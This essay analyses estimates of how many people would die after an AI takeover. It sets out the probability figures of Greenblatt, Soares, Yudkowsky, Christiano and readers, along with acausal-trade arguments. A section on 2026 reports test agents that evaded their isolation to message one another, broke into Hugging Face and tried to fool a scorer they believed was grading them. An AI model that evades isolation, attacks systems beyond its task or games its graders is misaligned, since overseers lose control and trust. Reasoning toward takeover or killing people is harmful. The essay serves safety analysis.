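Greenblatt doesn't give the separate figures in the last column, but they follow from his other figures. For killing to gain or keep power, extinction accounts for 5 of the 25 percentage points, and the other 20 are spread over the 95% of cases in which some people survive. For industry, he adds 7 points for cases where a high fraction dies and another 7 for cases where fewer do, spread over the remaining 85%. The 3% is based on the assumption that an AI that wanted to kill people but left some alive would kill about three quarters of them.

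If the three causes were independent, the chance of extinction would be 22% (1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.96), and an average of 36% of people would die in the other cases. These are close to Greenblatt's rounded numbers of 25% and 35%, which give a total of about 51% (25% plus 35% of the remaining 75%).

None of these figures shows when people would die. Greenblatt's has a 300-year limit, so deaths from a plague in the first week and from a slow collapse in the third century count equally.

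### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt thinks that rapid industrial growth would kill everyone by default, for example by overheating the Earth, unless the AI had some reason to prevent it. To prevent it, the AI could expand at full speed until its industry was about to make the planet unlivable, build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

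Moving eight billion people in a month means moving about 270 million a day, roughly twenty times as many as the world's airlines carry. Today's economy couldn't do that, but an industry large enough to overheat the Earth would be around a hundred times the size of today's, so a month is optimistic but not absurd.

The delay matters to the AI mainly because the universe is expanding, so some galaxies move out of reach each year it waits. If everything it could reach would slip away over about ten billion years, a one-year delay would lose it roughly one ten-billionth of the total. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would reduce the AI's eventual resources by well under a billionth.

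Leaving the Earth's environment intact would hold the AI back more than building shelters would. In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt estimates that it would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. Keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI with very little concern for people might therefore boil the oceans and keep people somewhere like the domes in Clymer's story.

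Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI would have at least this small motivation to keep people alive. He then allows a 20% chance that the motivation exists but isn't enough, for one of three reasons.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year of delay, it would lose almost 1% of what it hoped to gain by waiting a month, millions of times more than a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI cares less about distant gains and is more willing to accept a deal from humans.

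If several AIs were competing and industry doubled every month, an AI that paused for a month to shelter people would end up with half as much industry as a rival that didn't. This could deter AIs from pausing even if none were hostile to humans, as in Critch's Production Web. They could avoid the problem by agreeing to pause together, so the danger is greatest if they can't trust one another.

The AI might also never get around to sparing people. People and organisations are bad at pursuing minor goals unrelated to their main work, even when those goals would take little effort. A builder may prefer not to crush snails, but hardly any builder searches the site for them first. Greenblatt finds this plausible but unlikely for an AI that is planning a whole planet's industry.

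The chance that a small motivation exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance of a much larger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of these obstacles. This lowers the chance that the motivation is not enough from 20% to about 15%, and raises the 68% to 72%. Some AIs might not want rapid growth, which lowers the chance that industry kills a high fraction of people from 28% to about 25%.

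### Where a little concern might come from

An AI might care slightly about people because of its training. Greenblatt thinks it is fairly natural for a mind to respect the wishes of existing intelligent beings. Humans do this to some degree, and he thinks AIs might too, even if companies make no serious effort at alignment beyond what they need to sell their products.

Other beings, such as aliens who care about humans, might also reward the AI for keeping people alive. Greenblatt includes acausal trade, a bargain between parties that can't communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. In Christiano's example, a civilisation that had survived its own AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and give resources to the ones that behave kindly. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would then have a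 reason to be kind.

In the later discussion, Redwood Research's Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough on its own to use at least one ten-billionth of its resources to spare people. He put the chance that trade would give it enough reason at about 75%, provided that the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If those conditions held and the two chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But he agrees that they are linked, since a world in which kindness comes naturally to minds would make both more likely, so the combined chance should be lower.

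He had also become slightly more pessimistic about industry, now giving it a 35% chance of killing more than half of humanity and a 25% chance of causing something like extinction. With the other inputs unchanged, expected fatalities rise from 51% to about 57%.

Greenblatt attributes to trade perhaps 60% of the chance that an AI would have a reason to spare people, which looks too high. As one commenter pointed out, buyers might want different things. Some might pay for free and living humans, but others might prefer stored brain scans or a zoo. An AI that didn't yet know which buyers existed could scan everyone and keep its options open. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would consider as bad as death, but nobody has any evidence about the highest bidder.

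### The case that an AI would spare nobody

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would have several reasons to kill them. It could use the energy in living things. He recalls, without having checked recently, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. The AI could also enclose the Sun or take it apart, which would freeze Earth. And people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building one.

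Soares compares people with horses. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of those left are alive because people like having them around. An AI that liked people might keep some of them alive too. But he thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

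Christiano replied that the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover was more like 50% than 99%. He estimated that killing people would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so even a very weak preference for keeping them alive would be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would gladly spend much more than that on respecting gods they don't believe in or treating fictional characters well. Christiano couldn't think of any plausible account of AI psychology that would make total indifference nearly certain.

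Soares's own figure for living things supports Christiano, since it implies that they contain only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same land. The threat from a rival superintelligence is a better reason to kill people. Carl Shulman answered that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using few resources beyond what it would take to feed that person. If so, fear of a rival gives a secure AI little reason to kill, though it could still matter to an AI that had only just won.

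Soares then explained that his post covered only an AI that didn't care about humans at all. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace humans with an improved imitation. He compares this to people who decide to preserve nature but might also want to stop wild animals from suffering, which would change nature deeply. He and Christiano therefore disagree less about whether an AI would care at all than about whether it would care about the people now alive. Christiano can cite many cases of humans being kind when it required few resources, but there has been no superintelligence to show whether one would act the same way.

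In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024), Yudkowsky disputes the view that an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, which would reduce its energy by about 4.5 ten-billionths. Yudkowsky compares this to $77, the same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, and notes that Arnault doesn't send people $77 just because he can afford it.

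Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people could trade their work for sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this doesn't guarantee that the weaker one earns enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Similarly, the AI would leave people sunlight only if it valued their work more than its other uses for that sunlight.

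He also doesn't expect AIs to stop at a few solar panels. Companies train AI on harder and harder problems, which rewards systems that keep trying, and if one company built a less persistent AI, another would build a more profitable one.

On the LessWrong copy of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a commenter estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity. As a share of his wealth, that is more than a million times the share of the Sun's output that the AI would have to give up. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's essay, because Arnault gives money to causes he cares about. Yudkowsky also notes that eight billion human bodies run on only about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. So he agrees with Greenblatt that sparing people would take little of an AI's resources, but disagrees with him about whether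 an AI would want to. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky never engages with Christiano's arguments that an AI might want to. That is fair, although Yudkowsky says he set out to refute only the argument that an AI would spare people because it would have to give up so little.

In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, one reader argued that a slight preference for keeping people might not lead an AI to spare them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI that slightly liked having people around might similarly use every galaxy for something it liked more. Even a billionth of the reachable galaxies could be a whole galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a slight preference.

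Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, in which the AI gives up a tiny share of its resources even if that share is large in absolute terms. He thinks that even people who try to do the most good overall wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Humans clearly have both kinds of preference. Nobody knows which kind AI training would produce, so the 85% figure and any much lower number are both very hard to defend.

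### Changing the 85%

One reader of Redwood Research's notes put the chance of even slight concern much lower, at 10–15% at most. The reader attributed about 1 percentage point to training, 1 to trade with humans who survived in other branches of history, and 5–10 to dealings with aliens.

If 15% replaces 85% in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that an AI has a small concern for people and that this is enough to spare them falls from 68% to 12%. His 30% chance of a large concern must also fall, because an AI can't care a lot about people without caring a little. With the same small allowance for AIs that don't want rapid growth, industry would kill a high fraction of people in about 80% of takeovers, compared with 25% in his version. If extinction still followed in 60% of those cases, industry alone would cause extinction in about 48% of takeovers. Expected fatalities from all causes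 would be about 80%.

This one input therefore explains most of the gap between Greenblatt's estimate and the view that nearly everyone would die. Such estimates also change easily. A commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then lowered it to about 20%.

Another reader of Greenblatt's notes puts expected fatalities at about 89%, for different reasons. This reader expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly all of them. People would resist if the oceans were boiling, so the AI would have to exterminate them or lose. Armies, hospitals and power grids also limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise suddenly. The reader compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Finally, AIs may not be rational. Current systems that defy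 people often seem to have adopted a deluded or malicious persona, and an AI in that state might kill people even if doing so badly damaged its own interests.

The argument about resistance works well for an AI that starts to ruin the planet while people still have armies. It works less well for the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the AI already has the weapons, or for an AI that first moves people into shelters.

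The 89% also assumes that no takeover leaves nearly everyone alive. The reader gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a few people in a kind of zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover every future, with or without a takeover. To get 89%, takeovers must happen in all of the 37% of futures where more than 1% of people die and in no others, and about half of humanity must die in the 8% group, which gives (29 + 4) / 37. If AIs also took over in 10 of the other 63 percentage points and killed hardly anyone, expected fatalities in a takeover would fall to about 70%.

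### What AI agents did in 2026

Most of this debate took place before any AI system had caused serious trouble on its own initiative. In July 2026, some AI agents did so while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

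About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had worked out how to calculate the right answers without solving the tasks, but they thought an automated scorer would read their records and catch them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

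The attack on Hugging Face is not evidence that the agents wanted to harm people. They wanted good scores and thought Hugging Face had information that would help. However, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly joined in. The LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one that refused because it judged another agent's actions to be malicious. Most of the agents seem to have had some idea of right and wrong, but it was too weak to stop them even though they stood to gain very little. That is a small reason to doubt that a slight concern for people would be enough to make an AI in secure control spare them.

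It is weak evidence about concern for human life, because nobody's life was at stake, and an AI that breaks rules won't necessarily kill. The investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. According to OpenAI, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* points out that many of the attacks that came to light in 2026 involved models with their usual cybersecurity guardrails switched off.

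The agents were kinder to one another. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful. AIs that cooperate this well might avoid the kind of industrial race in which nobody can pause for humans without falling behind. But they could also divide the world among themselves and leave nothing for people, since being kind to other AIs doesn't guarantee being kind to humans.

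The agents also made a large mistake. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a scorer that read their records, but OpenAI wasn't using one. They could have had perfect scores just by submitting the answers they had calculated. Greenblatt allows that an AI might fail to spare people through error, and this incident makes such errors easier to imagine. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer errors, but even a few could be enough for it to fail to spare people.

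Cotra thinks that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" in the number of agents and their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She expects that within about six months, AI agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. If she is right, takeovers could come sooner than many people expect, but her forecast is not evidence of how long people would live afterwards.

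### When each motive would kill

The possible reasons for killing people lead to deaths at different times.

| Reason | When people would die |
|---|---|
| To gain or keep power | Before secure control, or soon after it |
| To prevent a rival superintelligence | As soon as the AI can do without human workers |
| A wish to kill | Any time after the AI can do without them |
| Industrial growth on Earth | After roughly five to ten doublings from today's industry |
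| Enclosing the Sun | Later still |

Soares and Yudkowsky both use the loss of sunlight as an example of how an AI's industry could kill people, but other effects of that industry would probably kill them first. Christiano considers climate damage from rapid growth much more important than the loss of sunlight. An AI racing a rival would reach lethal levels of industry sooner and would be less willing to pause there.

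About 25 of Greenblatt's 51 percentage points are deaths around the time of the takeover, assuming that killing to gain or keep power is as deadly in cases where industry later kills the survivors as in other cases. The other 26 points are later deaths, mostly from industry. Replacing 85% with 15% raises the later deaths to about 55 points but leaves the early ones unchanged, because Greenblatt thinks a very small concern for people wouldn't stop an AI from killing them to win. The dispute over small concern is therefore about people who have already survived the takeover.

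A long wait could improve those people's chances. Trade with distant beings can move an AI to spare people only if the AI is clever enough to think such trades through before it kills anyone. Greenblatt thinks the AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027* probably could have done so by the time they attacked. He also says that killing people then hardly improved the AIs' chances of holding power, since they had already won. Even a slight concern for people could therefore have prevented that attack, though not the one in Clymer's story.
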